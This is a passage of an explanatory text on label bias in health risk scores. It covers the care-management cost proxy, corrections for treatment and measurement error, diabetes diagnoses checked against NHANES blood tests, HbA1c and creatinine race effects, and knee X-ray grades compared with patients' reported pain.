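Boeschoten and colleagues tested each indicator against the other seven, so cost was part of the standard when they tested the number of conditions. Each estimate assumes that the other seven indicators are free of DIF, yet all eight confidence intervals exclude zero. The estimates are good evidence that the indicators imply different racial gaps in health, but they can't establish which indicators are right.

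The released data are probably not as bad as the case in the last row of the table. Blood pressure doesn't depend on what a hospital bills, although it is recorded only for patients who have it measured. Avoidable cost may err in the opposite direction from total cost, because people who can't get regular care sometimes end up in the emergency room. A latent variable model needs indicators like these, whose errors arise in different ways.

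### Cost and illness among enrolled patients

The latent model, like the original audit, uses each patient's outcomes as recorded, but the program was meant to change those outcomes. A nurse who calls every week might prevent a hospital stay, and might also notice symptoms that lead to a new diagnosis.

*Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* gives the example of a hypothetical patient who would have an undiagnosed heart attack without the program, but with it would avoid the heart attack and be mistakenly diagnosed with one. Enrolling this patient changes both the true outcome and the error in the record.

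To look for such an effect, the researchers split the synthetic patients at the program's 55th-percentile threshold, once by cost and once by number of chronic conditions. They treated having many conditions as the true outcome and high cost as its proxy, so a false positive is a patient with few conditions but high costs, and a false negative is a patient with many conditions but low costs.

| Patients | Number | False positive rate | False negative rate |
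|---|---|---|---|
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Enrolled | 452 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Cost was a poor proxy for both enrolled and unenrolled patients, but its error rates differed between the groups. If half of a set of patients had many conditions, 49% of the set would have high costs under the error rates for unenrolled patients, compared with about 76% under the rates for enrolled patients.

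The researchers note that this is what we would see if closer supervision raised enrolled patients' costs. However, enrollment was not random. Doctors chose mainly from patients with high scores, and the score predicts cost. A patient with few conditions but a high score is likely to be expensive with or without a care manager, so selection alone could produce a high false positive rate and a low false negative rate.

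Comparing enrolled and unenrolled patients with similar scores would remove much of this problem, but it wouldn't account for whatever else doctors noticed when they chose whom to enroll. The researchers acknowledge that such unmeasured differences could explain their result. The table therefore shows that cost relates to health differently among enrolled patients, but not that the program causes the difference.

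### Correcting for treatment and error together

A hospital deciding whom to enroll wants to know what would happen to each patient without the program. Let T₀ be that outcome and T₁ the outcome with the program, and let Y₀ and Y₁ be the corresponding values in the records. The hospital sees only Y₁ for enrolled patients and only Y₀ for everyone else.

The correction in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* starts from an equation that links recorded risk to true risk. Write D for enrollment, with d equal to 1 or 0, and let αd and βd be the false positive and false negative rates of the record in each case. Then

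recorded risk = (1 − βd) × true risk + αd × (1 − true risk).

Solving for the true risk gives

true risk = (recorded risk − αd) / (1 − αd − βd).

For unenrolled patients with a recorded risk of 49%, the true risk is (0.49 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37 − 0.39) = 50%. Applying the whole population's error rates (0.37 and 0.38) to enrolled patients with a recorded risk of 76% would give a true risk of 156%, which is impossible, so the correction needs separate error rates for enrolled and unenrolled patients.

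The method makes this adjustment during training, by changing the loss. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the ordinary penalties for a prediction when the true outcome is yes or no, a patient with a recorded yes contributes

[(1 − αd)ℓ₁ − βdℓ₀] / (1 − αd − βd),

and a patient with a recorded no contributes the mirror image, with the two error rates and the two penalties exchanged. Averaged over the errors in the record, this equals the penalty that the true outcomes would have given.

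A second adjustment deals with selection. A model of what happens without the program must be trained on unenrolled patients, but doctors enrolled many high-risk patients, so few are left in that group. The method gives each unenrolled patient a weight of P(D = 0) / P(D = 0 | X). If 99% of all patients are unenrolled but only half of those with a particular kind of record are, each unenrolled patient with that kind of record counts about twice.

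The correction rests on four assumptions:

- The error rates depend only on enrollment and the true outcome, so they are the same for every kind of patient.
- The record reflects the outcome under the decision that the hospital actually made.
- Among patients with the same inputs, enrollment is unrelated to what would happen to them with or without the program.
- Every kind of patient has some chance of being enrolled and some chance of not being enrolled.

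The first assumption rules out measurement error that differs by race, the main concern in the original audit. The researchers say it may be unreasonable in this setting and suggest combining their method with others that allow error rates to differ by group. The third assumption fails if doctors respond to something missing from the data, such as how confused a patient seemed at the last visit. The fourth is less of a concern here because, although patients with low scores had little chance of enrollment, predicting outcomes without the program requires only that some patients of each kind were not enrolled.

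### Where the error rates come from

The error rates are usually unknown, and estimating them takes outside knowledge. The equation for recorded risk has two unknowns, so a developer who knows the true risk at two points, which the paper calls anchors, can solve for both. An anchor can be a type of patient who certainly doesn't have the disease, a type who certainly does, or the disease's true prevalence.

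Suppose the lowest recorded risk for any type of patient is 5%, and those patients are truly healthy. Then the false positive rate must be 5%. If a survey puts the true prevalence at 20% and the records show 17%, then 0.17 = (1 − β) × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80, so the false negative rate, β, is 35%.

The researchers tested the method on simulated patients whose true outcomes they knew, using five combinations of error rates. The table shows how accurately each approach, trained on 60,000 patients, predicted the outcome without treatment.

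| What the model corrected for | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47–56% |
| Label error only, by using the true outcomes | 60–62% |
| Treatment only | 51–75% |
| Both, with estimated error rates | 65–69% |
| Both, with the correct error rates | 73–75% |
| Both, by using the true outcomes without treatment | 77% |

Removing the label error alone was not enough, because the model still averaged outcomes with and without treatment. Correcting for treatment alone worked well when false positives and false negatives were equally common, but badly when there were only false negatives, as happens when diagnoses are missed.

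The team also used data from Oregon's 2008 lottery for public health insurance, in which chance decided who could apply. They treated new diagnoses of chronic conditions as the truth and deliberately corrupted some of them. Given the correct error rates, the method estimated the lottery's effect about as well as a model trained on the uncorrupted diagnoses. When the error rates had to be estimated, the results depended on the anchors, which are assumptions about the people at the extremes of risk. The method did poorly when the researchers assumed that some people were certain to be diagnosed, since the highest predicted risk in the data was only about 85%. It did well when they supplied the true prevalence and assumed that some people had no risk. A hospital with only the corrupted labels could not have checked which assumption was right.

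### Does enrollment undermine the original audit?

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues had already reported several experiments that ruled out a large effect of the program on the blood pressure and laboratory results they used. They explained that such an effect would have made these measures hard to use in the audit. According to *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, they also checked whether the program affected Black and White patients differently and found no difference. The 2023 paper therefore concludes that its results probably don't change the audit's main conclusions.

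The two sets of findings are compatible because the 2019 checks concerned health and differences by race, while the 2023 error rates describe how cost relates to illness among enrolled patients. Obermeyer and colleagues expected care management to raise some kinds of spending.

The program was also small, so enrollment is unlikely to have distorted the audit much. Only 1.3% of patient-years involved enrollment. Even if all of them had come from the top 3% of scores, about 43% of that group would have been enrolled. If the shares were similar for Black and White patients, creating an average gap of one condition across the group would have required the program to add 2.3 more recorded conditions per enrolled Black patient than per enrolled White patient, which is hard to believe.

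A hospital that enrolls most of its high-scoring patients in the program doesn't have this protection. If it retrains its score every few years on its own records, the patients the program helped most will look as though they never needed it.

### Auditing scores that trigger treatment

Treatment can distort an audit even when the records contain no errors. Suppose two groups with a score of 20% both have a 20% risk without treatment, and that treatment halves the risk. If doctors treat 80% of group a and 20% of group b, the outcome rates will be 12% and 18%, and an auditor will wrongly conclude that the same score corresponds to different untreated risks in the two groups. Treatment can also hide a real difference in risk. If the untreated risks are 20% and 30%, and doctors treat nobody in group a and two-thirds of group b, both groups will have an outcome rate of 20%.

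*A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) points out that leaving treatment out of the model doesn't solve the problem, because past treatment has already affected the outcomes. The paper, which is not specific to health, proposes predicting everyone's outcome under the same distribution of treatments, rather than under the treatments that similar people received in the past. This would suit a hospital that wants to remove the effects of unequal earlier care. For choosing whom to enroll, the outcome without the program is more relevant.

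Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, audit scores against that untreated outcome. They estimate it with two models, one that predicts the outcome among untreated patients and one that predicts who gets treated. In the standard form of this method, a treated patient's estimate is the first model's prediction, m. An untreated patient's estimate is

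m + (Y − m) / (1 − p),

where p is the second model's estimate of the patient's chance of treatment. The correction counts for more when untreated patients of that kind are rare. The method is called "doubly robust" because its averages approach the right answer in large samples if either model is correct, even if the other is wrong.

Their procedure also searches for groups in which a score is poorly calibrated, so an auditor doesn't have to name them in advance. It looks for the characteristic along which predicted risks and estimated untreated outcomes differ most, splits the patients there, and repeats the search within each part. In simulations with 1,000 patients, it reported a difference in 4.8% of cases where none existed, close to the intended 5%, and detected large miscalibration in 94%.

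Neher and Wolfson then applied the procedure to six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using 30,510 patients from a trial in the early 1990s. The models had similar overall accuracy, but the procedure found subgroups in which each predicted too many or too few deaths. Age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure most consistently defined these subgroups.

The trial was a favorable test because it randomly assigned patients to the two clot-dissolving drugs that the researchers compared. In a care-management program, the method would again have to assume that the data include everything that influenced both enrollment and outcomes. Death is also much easier to record than illness. Neher and Wolfson's method corrects for treatment but takes the recorded outcome as true, so if doctors missed more disease in one group, it would also underestimate untreated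 disease in that group.

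## Diabetes risk: recorded diagnoses checked against blood tests

A blood test can detect type 2 diabetes in people who were never diagnosed. Auditors had no such test for care management. A national health survey in the United States tests the blood of a sample of the population and asks the same people about past diagnoses. Researchers can therefore train a score on the diagnoses and check it against the blood results.

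### Who has diabetes without a diagnosis

Diabetes can go unnoticed for years, so the chance that it is recorded depends on how often a person sees a doctor. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that Black patients go to primary care less often than White patients with the same health-related attributes. A label based on diagnoses would then have differential measurement error, because it would miss a larger share of diabetes cases in Black patients than in White patients.

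In the US, up to 37% of Black adults with diabetes had no diagnosis in 2011–2012, compared with 25–32% of White adults and up to 49% of Hispanic adults, according to the National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Undiagnosed Diabetes in U.S. Adults* (2022), which covers 30,492 people surveyed between 1988 and 2020, found the highest shares of undiagnosed cases among Asian Americans and people without access to health care, at 23% to 61% depending on the group. "Without access" meant having no insurance, no usual place to get care or no recent visit, according to medwireNews (2022).

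### A survey that tests blood

Staff of the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) select people at random from the US population living outside institutions such as nursing homes. They interview participants at home, then examine them and draw blood in mobile centers. Participants get the same laboratory tests regardless of how recently they have seen a doctor.

*Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults* (Gwira, Fryar and Gu, 2024) uses the survey's interviews and blood tests to separate diagnosed from undiagnosed diabetes. Adults count as diagnosed if they say a doctor or other health professional has ever told them they have diabetes, not counting during pregnancy. They count as undiagnosed if they say no but have a fasting blood glucose of at least 126 mg/dL or an HbA1c of at least 6.5%. In 2021–2023, 11.3% of adults had diagnosed diabetes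 and 4.5% had undiagnosed diabetes, so slightly more than a quarter of all cases were undiagnosed.

The total has to include both diagnosed cases and those found only by blood test. A patient whose medication works well may have normal blood sugar on the day of the survey, so a blood test alone would count some treated patients as not having diabetes. The combined outcome misses a case only if the person has no diagnosis and tests below the cut-offs.

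The combined outcome can also overcount diabetes, because doctors normally confirm a high result with another test and the survey usually relies on one. For 2017 to March 2020, Gwira and colleagues' age-adjusted figures imply that 28% of cases were undiagnosed. *Undiagnosed Diabetes in U.S. Adults* reports 17.8% for the same period after adjusting for variation in a person's results between tests, and 9.5% when both fasting glucose and HbA1c had to be high. The error in the diagnosis label therefore depends heavily on how strictly we define diabetes.

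### A score trained on diagnoses

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used data from about 18,000 NHANES participants from 2011 to 2018 who were 18 to 70 years old, were not pregnant and had a body mass index (BMI) between 18.5 and 50. They trained models to estimate each person's chance of having diabetes now, rather than of developing it later, and compared the estimates with rates of the combined outcome.

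| Training label | Inputs | Estimated risk compared with the combined outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis or blood test | Age and BMI | Too low for Asian, Black and Hispanic people, too high for White people |
| Diagnosis or blood test | Age, BMI, race and ethnicity | About right for every group |
| Diagnosis only | Age, BMI, race and ethnicity | Too low for every group, especially Asian, Black and Hispanic people |

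The last two rows differ only in the label. The model in the middle row was well calibrated, so missing inputs or an overly simple formula can't explain the gap in the last row. This is unusually clear evidence of label bias, because audits of finished commercial scores rarely include such a comparison.

The model in the last row could have passed an audit against diagnoses. At a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% of each group would have a diagnosis, so any racial gap in total diabetes at that score must be a gap in undiagnosed diabetes. HealthDay reported that, in the whole population, 3.9% of White adults had undiagnosed diabetes, compared with 5.2% of Black adults and 7.5% of both Hispanic and Asian adults. These figures don't adjust for age or weight, but they show the same pattern as the model's errors.

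The top row shows a similar-looking problem with a different cause. Asian Americans get diabetes at lower body weights than White Americans, so a model without race or ethnicity underestimates Asian Americans' risk even when its labels are good. Among people with an estimated risk of 1%, about 0.5% of White people and 1.6% of Asian people had diabetes. Adding race as an input fixed this gap, but the model in the last row already used race and was still wrong.

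### What the error costs

The researchers used a screening cut-off of 1.5%, the risk above which earlier work suggested that people typically benefit from a diabetes test. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, turned this cut-off into a simple measure of value. If a test costs one unit of money and trouble, and finding a case is worth 70 units, then testing a person with risk p has an expected net value of

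70p − 1.

This is zero at a risk of about 1.4%. If doctors missed 25% of cases in White people and 37% in Black people at every level of risk, a score trained on diagnoses would assign a risk of 1.5% to White people whose true risk was 2.0% and to Black people whose true risk was 2.4%. Failing to test someone just below the cut-off would then lose about 0.4 units for a White person and 0.7 for a Black person, or $40 and $67 if a test costs $100.

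Few people are in this position. With scores based on the combined outcome and race, 76% of White people and 88% to 93% of people in the other three groups scored above 1.5%, and many would still do so with a worse label. Similarly, when Coots and colleagues added race to a model with good labels, the estimates improved a great deal, but 84% of Asian people and at least 93% of people in each other group got the same screening recommendation as before. The average gain was worth about $1.50 a person.

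This reassurance applies to a cheap test that a health system can offer to everyone who would benefit. If there were only enough tests for the riskiest half of Americans, the cut-off would rise to about 6%, and Coots and colleagues estimate that using race would then help minority groups about ten times as much. A biased label would also matter more, because with the same shares of cases missed, a score of 6% would mean a true risk of 8.0% for White people and 9.5% for Black people, and those turned away would lose a test that was clearly worth having. The diabetes prevention course in the earlier examples is closer to this case because its places are limited.

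### Latent severity and the threshold for diagnosis

A developer who has both diagnoses and blood tests can train a model on the combined outcome, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues did. Most developers have only diagnoses. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard try to estimate the true risk from diagnoses alone by modeling how doctors come to miss cases. They tested the method on the same survey data, using the blood results only to check the model's estimates.

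Their model gives every person a latent severity, U, which depends on inputs such as age and BMI plus random variation. A person has diabetes if U ≥ 0. A doctor diagnoses it only if

U − t − e ≥ 0,

where t is a threshold that depends on insurance and e is a small positive amount that varies between people, for example because some put off going to the doctor. The threshold is higher for uninsured people. Take two people with U = 0.30 and e = 0.05. Both have diabetes. With the thresholds that the researchers chose, 0.21 for insured people and 0.38 for uninsured people, only the insured person gets a diagnosis.

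The model assumes that nobody has a false diagnosis. It also implies that doctors miss a smaller share of cases among high-risk people, who tend to be further past the threshold. A falling share is more realistic than the constant shares in the screening example above.

The researchers couldn't determine the thresholds from the diagnoses, so they used figures from *Undiagnosed Diabetes in U.S. Adults*. In that study, about 14% of adults had diabetes, and doctors had missed 16% of cases in insured people and 29% in uninsured people.

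Each threshold is the logarithm of the odds of having diabetes minus the logarithm of the odds of having a diagnosis. If 14% of people have diabetes, the odds of having it are 0.14/0.86, and their logarithm is about −1.8. Among uninsured people, 71% of cases are diagnosed, so 0.71 × 14% = 9.9% of uninsured people have a diagnosis, and the logarithm of those odds is about −2.2. The paper gives the difference as 0.38. The same calculation with 84% gives about 0.21 for insured people.

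This calculation leaves out e. Including it raises the missed shares that the model implies to roughly 22% and 33%, so the model corrects for somewhat more error than the outside figures suggest.

Suppose we ignore e, and a model trained on diagnoses predicts a 10% risk, which is odds of 0.111. For an insured person, we multiply the odds by exp(0.21) = 1.23, which gives a true risk of 12.1%. For an uninsured person, we multiply by exp(0.38) = 1.46 and get 14.0%.

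### How the threshold model did

The researchers compared their threshold model with two ordinary regressions trained on diagnoses, one with insurance as an input and one without. Both regressions underestimated diabetes risk. Adding insurance made the underestimate worse for uninsured people, because the regression treated their lower rate of diagnosis as a sign of better health. The threshold model instead used insurance to raise their estimated risk. Its predictions for insured and uninsured people closely matched those of a regression trained on the true outcomes.

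| Model | Log score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on diagnoses, without insurance | −0.333 | 85.8% |
| Regression on diagnoses, with insurance | −0.333 | 85.8% |
| Threshold model | −0.324 | 86.2% |
| Regression on the true outcomes | −0.324 | 86.1% |

The log score is closer to zero, and so better, when a model gives a higher probability to what turned out to be true. The threshold model matched the log score of the regression on true outcomes, but the gap it closed was small. Accuracy is even less informative here, because if 14% of people have diabetes, a model that predicted nobody had it would be right 86% of the time. The match between predicted and actual risk for uninsured people is better evidence for the method.

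The test also favored the model, because the outside figures and the people used to check it both came from NHANES, with overlapping survey years. The model was not given the blood results, but its thresholds already reflected a summary of them. A hospital in one city would have to assume that national figures described its own patients.

The thresholds also depend only on insurance. If doctors miss more diabetes in insured Asian Americans than in insured White Americans, this model does not correct that error. A developer could add thresholds for race and ethnicity, but each would need its own outside figure, and Mikhaeil and colleagues warn that this use of race may raise legal problems.

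### When the outside figures are wrong

Mikhaeil and colleagues used simulated data about crime and arrests, not diabetes, to test the effect of wrong assumptions. For these data, their model needed two outside numbers: how strongly policing in a neighborhood is related to offending, and how strongly offending is related to arrest. Predictions were less accurate when either number was wrong, and the first had to be right to prevent errors that varied systematically with neighborhood.

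Suppose a developer corrects a risk score by assuming that doctors miss 29% of diabetes cases among uninsured people, but doctors at this hospital miss half. Half is plausible, given the range of 23% to 61% for people with poor access to care and Asian Americans. At a predicted diagnosis risk of 10%, the corrected score would be 14%, but the true risk would be about 19%. The correction would move the score in the right direction but remove less than half of the error. If doctors instead missed only 16%, the true risk would be about 12%, and the corrected score would be too high.

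The developer could not detect either mistake from the hospital's diagnoses. A developer who tried a range of assumed values, as the researchers recommend, would report a risk of 12% to 19% instead of 14%, and the clinic would know how much the estimate depended on the assumption. Testing the blood of a few hundred randomly chosen patients would narrow the range.

### HbA1c at the same blood sugar

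So far the blood test has served as the truth, but it may itself have differential measurement error. The test measures HbA1c, the percentage of hemoglobin (the protein in red blood cells that carries oxygen) with glucose attached. That percentage depends on how much glucose is in the blood, but also on how long the red cells live and how readily glucose attaches.

Several studies have found higher HbA1c in Black than in White Americans with similar blood sugar. The review *HbA1c Performance in African Descent Populations in the United States* includes one study that found this difference at every level of fasting glucose. In another, the participants had no diabetes according to a glucose tolerance test, which measures blood sugar after a sugary drink. Black participants' HbA1c was 0.19 percentage points higher on average than White participants' (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.24).

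The gap appears to be larger in people whose blood sugar is already somewhat high. *The Sickle Effect* describes a study of 3,189 people with impaired glucose tolerance, a stage before diabetes. Average HbA1c, after adjustment for other characteristics related to it, was 6.18% in Black participants and 5.78% in White participants, a difference of 0.40 percentage points. Asian and Hispanic participants were in between, at 6.00% and 5.93%.

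### The dispute over the cause

Nobody has established why the gap exists. *The Sickle Effect* lists possible causes, which are differences in how long red cells survive, in how readily glucose attaches to hemoglobin and in genes unrelated to blood sugar. One of the reviewed studies found evidence against another possible cause, sickle cell trait, a gene variant that is more common in people of African descent. The relationship between HbA1c and glucose was the same in Black people with and without the trait.

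Black participants may really have had higher blood sugar that the comparison tests missed, but this can't easily explain all the results. Fasting glucose is measured at a single moment and doesn't show how blood sugar changes after meals. However, *Effect of ethnicity on HbA1c levels in individuals without diabetes* includes a study of 2,545 people in which the racial difference in HbA1c stayed about the same after researchers adjusted for both fasting glucose and glucose two hours after a glucose drink.

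Studies that track glucose over many days should give a better answer. *Disparities in Glycemic Outcomes Persist in Youth with Type 1 Diabetes* cites two that found higher HbA1c in Black patients at similar average glucose, but notes that one relied on fingerstick readings and the other on only 14 days of continuous glucose monitor data. HbA1c reflects glucose over a few months, a much longer period than those 14 days.

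Measuring glucose over a short window can exaggerate the HbA1c gap between Black and White patients with the same measured glucose. Suppose long-term average glucose is 180 mg/dL in Black patients and 160 in White patients, and each patient's two-week average is a noisy measure of their long-term average. Among patients who measure 170, Black patients are more likely to be below their long-term average and White patients above theirs. The Black patients will then have higher HbA1c because their long-term glucose is higher, even if the same long-term glucose produces the same HbA1c in both groups. Adjusting for one or two glucose tests has the same problem, so the 0.40 figure may partly reflect real illness.

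Some of the evidence for an offset is weaker still. The review of HbA1c in people of African descent classes a study of Black women as showing a "greater risk of false positives" because 54% had an HbA1c above 5.7% (the usual cut-off for prediabetes) and no previous diagnosis. We would see the same result if their doctors had missed real disease.

Even if the offset is real, a fixed correction for Black patients would be a mistake. *Can HbA1c Alone Be Safely Used to Guide Insulin Therapy* found that young East Africans with type 1 diabetes and an HbA1c above 7% had considerably lower average glucose than mostly American comparison groups with the same HbA1c. In *Personalized Hemoglobin A1c Shows Better Correlation with Mean Glucose*, results from Ugandan patients matched neither the data from Black and White Americans nor the standard conversion curve.

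### Does the diabetes audit survive?

If HbA1c is higher in Black people than in others with the same blood glucose, an audit that relies on HbA1c can make a fair risk score look biased against Black people.

A small offset in HbA1c results can greatly change how many people reach the cut-off for diabetes. Suppose that of 1,000 people without a diagnosis, 20 have an HbA1c of at least 6.5% and another 30 are between 6.2% and 6.5%. Adding 0.3 percentage points to everyone's result would raise the number counted as having undiagnosed diabetes from 20 to 50, with no change in anyone's blood sugar. Such an offset could explain part of the gap that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found if their blood test was HbA1c.

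Black people's higher HbA1c at the same glucose level probably doesn't explain the whole gap in undiagnosed diabetes. medwireNews reports that undiagnosed diabetes was more common in ethnic minorities even under the strict definition, which requires both high fasting glucose and high HbA1c. That definition excludes anyone with normal fasting glucose, however high their HbA1c. The offset could still make some difference, because Black people with high fasting glucose would be more likely to meet the HbA1c requirement too. The evidence is therefore stronger for the direction of the label bias than for its size.

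Together, the two flawed outcomes can bound the true gap in diabetes between Black and White patients with the same score. The gap in diagnoses is a lower bound if doctors miss a larger share of diabetes in Black patients, and the gap in the combined outcome is an upper bound if the blood test overstates diabetes in Black patients. For the model trained on diagnoses, the lower bound is about zero and the upper bound is the gap that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues observed.

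Fasting glucose would avoid the problem with hemoglobin, but it varies more from day to day, and people have to fast before the test. Auditors often prefer HbA1c for convenience. *RISED* (2026), an evaluation framework for medical AI, uses HbA1c as the measure of need to audit a diabetes model on 4,096 people from the 2021–2023 survey. *RISED* notes that HbA1c is less circular than the diagnosis label but shares causes with the model's inputs. A comparison between Black and White people would also have to allow for the offset in HbA1c.

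### HbA1c in the care-management audit

In the care-management audit, Black patients' HbA1c was 0.6 points higher than that of White patients with the same risk score. Subtracting an offset of 0.19 to 0.40 points would leave a difference of about 0.2 to 0.4 points. This adjustment is rough because the offsets come from people without diabetes, whereas many of the hospital's tested patients had it.

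The estimated 30% difference in death rates implied by the HbA1c gap would also shrink, to about 10% to 20% if the relationship is proportional. Obermeyer and colleagues' main conclusion is safer because it also rests on chronic conditions and blood pressure, and hemoglobin does not affect how a cuff measures blood pressure.

The condition count depends partly on HbA1c, though, because doctors use the test to diagnose diabetes. If HbA1c reads higher in Black patients than in White patients with the same blood sugar, doctors would diagnose some Black patients at lower blood sugar. This error would add conditions to Black patients' records, whereas missed visits and tests would leave conditions out. It might explain a little of the difference in uncomplicated diabetes (22% of Black patients and 8% of White patients), but probably not most of it.

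### Creatinine and kidney function

Creatinine is a waste product, mostly from muscle, that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A high level usually means that the kidneys are working poorly, but people can also have high levels because their bodies produce more creatinine.

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine with an equation that also uses age and sex. Older equations also used race and gave Black patients higher estimates than non-Black patients of the same age and sex with the same creatinine. Critics objected that this made Black patients look healthier than they were and could delay their access to transplants. Coots, Linn and colleagues, in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, reply that the adjustment was meant to make the estimates accurate on average for both Black and non-Black patients. When hospitals simply dropped it, the estimates typically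 became too low for Black patients.

If that is right, Black patients have higher creatinine on average than White patients with equally healthy kidneys. The higher creatinine that Obermeyer and colleagues found in Black patients at the same score would then be partly unrelated to kidney health, and should count for less than the blood pressure gap. Black patients' higher rate of kidney failure in the hospital's records is better evidence. If doctors there used the older equations, which were standard for many years, the race adjustment would have led them to diagnose less kidney disease in Black patients, not more.

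Cystatin C, a protein that the kidneys also filter, is a practical alternative to creatinine. Researchers have revised one of the equations to use it in place of race, and Coots, Linn and colleagues report that the revised equation's estimates are approximately calibrated across groups. An auditor with stored blood samples could measure cystatin C and compare kidney function at equal scores without having to decide how much of the creatinine gap reflects a real difference in kidney function.

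## Knee osteoarthritis: radiologists' grades checked against patients' pain

A medical record can understate disease even when the patient had the right test, if the expert who read the test missed something. This may happen with knee osteoarthritis, in which cartilage wears away and the bone around the joint changes shape. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than White patients whose X-rays get the same severity grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may make the same damage hurt more, or the grade may miss damage that causes pain. The cause affects whether surgery or counseling is more likely to help.

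In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from their knee X-rays and compared its predictions with the radiologists' grades.

### The Kellgren-Lawrence grade

The standard scale comes from Kellgren and Lawrence (1957), in *Radiological Assessment of Osteo-Arthrosis*. The World Health Organization recognized it in 1961, according to *Review of CNN-Based Approaches for Preprocessing, Segmentation and Classification of Knee Osteoarthritis*. Its grades are usually described as follows:

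| Grade | Appearance on the X-ray |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs of osteoarthritis |
| 1 | Doubtful narrowing of the joint space, possible bone spurs |
| 2 | Definite spurs, possible narrowing |
| 3 | Moderate spurs, definite narrowing, some hardening of the bone |
| 4 | Large spurs, marked narrowing, severe hardening, deformed bone ends |

Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando (2016), in *Classifications in Brief*, trace the Kellgren-Lawrence scale to Kellgren's work on rheumatism among coal miners in northwest England. To test it, two observers graded 510 X-rays of eight joints from 85 people aged 55 to 64, chosen at random from an urban population. Their grades for knees had a correlation of 0.83, the highest for any joint.

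High agreement means that observers see the same features, but those features may not be the ones that cause pain. The grade is only modestly correlated even with visible damage. Kohn and colleagues describe a later study in which surgeons looked inside the knee with a camera. The correlation between the grade and cartilage damage was 0.30 for standard front-view X-rays and 0.42 for X-rays of the bent knee. The scale also has no grade for a knee that has lost cartilage without growing spurs, and it doesn't cover arthritis behind the kneecap.

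Pierson and colleagues point out that the scale was developed in white British populations. Its creators therefore had little chance to notice a feature that matters mainly in other populations, though this doesn't prove that the scale works badly for those populations.

The grade can determine who gets a knee replacement. Pierson and colleagues write that the formal guideline requires only some evidence of damage on an X-ray, although patients with higher grades are more likely to have surgery. Some payers are stricter. The insurer Premera's policy, *Knee Arthroplasty in Adults* (2024), requires grade 3 or 4, or bone with no cartilage left on it, for a patient with osteoarthritis. Evolent (2015), last revised in 2024, requires grade 3 or 4, or an equivalent description of the X-ray, in most such cases. *Indication criteria for total hip or knee arthroplasty in osteoarthritis* found that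 professional bodies also differ: the British Orthopaedic Association's 2013 criteria used the grade, while European criteria from 2003 required only radiological evidence of the disease. Under the stricter rules, a patient with disabling pain and a grade of 2 may not qualify, even if the surgeon recommends the operation.

### The patients and their pain

The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of Americans aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Pierson and colleagues used data from 4,172 of its 4,796 participants, each seen up to five times over four years. Each of the 36,369 observations was one knee at one visit.

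Patients rated their pain with a questionnaire called KOOS, which asks how often each knee hurts and how much it hurts during activities such as straightening the leg. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower scores mean more pain. The researchers counted scores of 86.1 or below as severe pain.

The researchers set aside 1,295 patients, about 16% of them Black, and didn't analyze their data until the model was final. In this group, Black patients had severe pain in 58% of observations, compared with 38% for all patients. Their average pain score was 10.6 points worse than that of non-Black patients, 97% of whom were White. By the standard definition, a grade of at least 2, 56% of Black patients' knees had osteoarthritis, compared with 46% of knees overall. But among patients with the same grade, the racial gap in pain was still 9.7 points.

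### A model trained on pain

The model was a convolutional neural network, which learns visual patterns from examples. It had already been trained on ordinary photographs, and the researchers trained it further on X-rays from the other 2,877 patients. Its only input was an X-ray of both knees, since a difference between them might help predict pain.

During training, the network also had to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features, such as spurs and narrowing. Its loss for one knee was

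(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ(Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²,

where Y is the pain score, the C's are the radiologists' readings, hats mark predictions, and λ sets how much the readings count. The second term pushed the network toward medically meaningful patterns. Pain remained the main target, and the researchers chose the final settings by how well the network predicted it.

They then regressed reported pain on group and severity, measuring severity once with the grade and once with the network's prediction. The coefficient on group is the gap in pain between people with equal severity. The table gives the gaps in KOOS points.

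| Comparison | Total gap | Gap at equal grade | Gap at equal network score | Share explained by grade | Share explained by network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and non-Black | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The network explained 4.7 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the radiologists' grade did (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). The interval is wide because the grade explained so little of the gap. The share explained by the network was also uncertain, with an interval of 33% to 56%.

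The network explained almost as much of the gap when the researchers sorted its predictions into five categories of the same sizes as the radiologists' grades, so its advantage did not come from finer detail. Its category matched the radiologists' grade only 49% of the time. In the 22% of observations that had radiologists' readings of MRI scans, those readings explained 32% of the income gap and 22% of the education gap, but only 2% of the racial gap. The network explained more of all three, including 52% of the racial gap.

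### An expert's judgment as the suspect label

In the care-management case, developers replaced cost with a measure of illness based on doctors' diagnoses. In the knee study, the suspect label is the radiologists' grade, and patients' own reports of pain replace it. Mullainathan, a coauthor of both studies, says in his slides that training a model on the grade automates the radiologist, while training it on pain can uncover things the radiologist doesn't look for.

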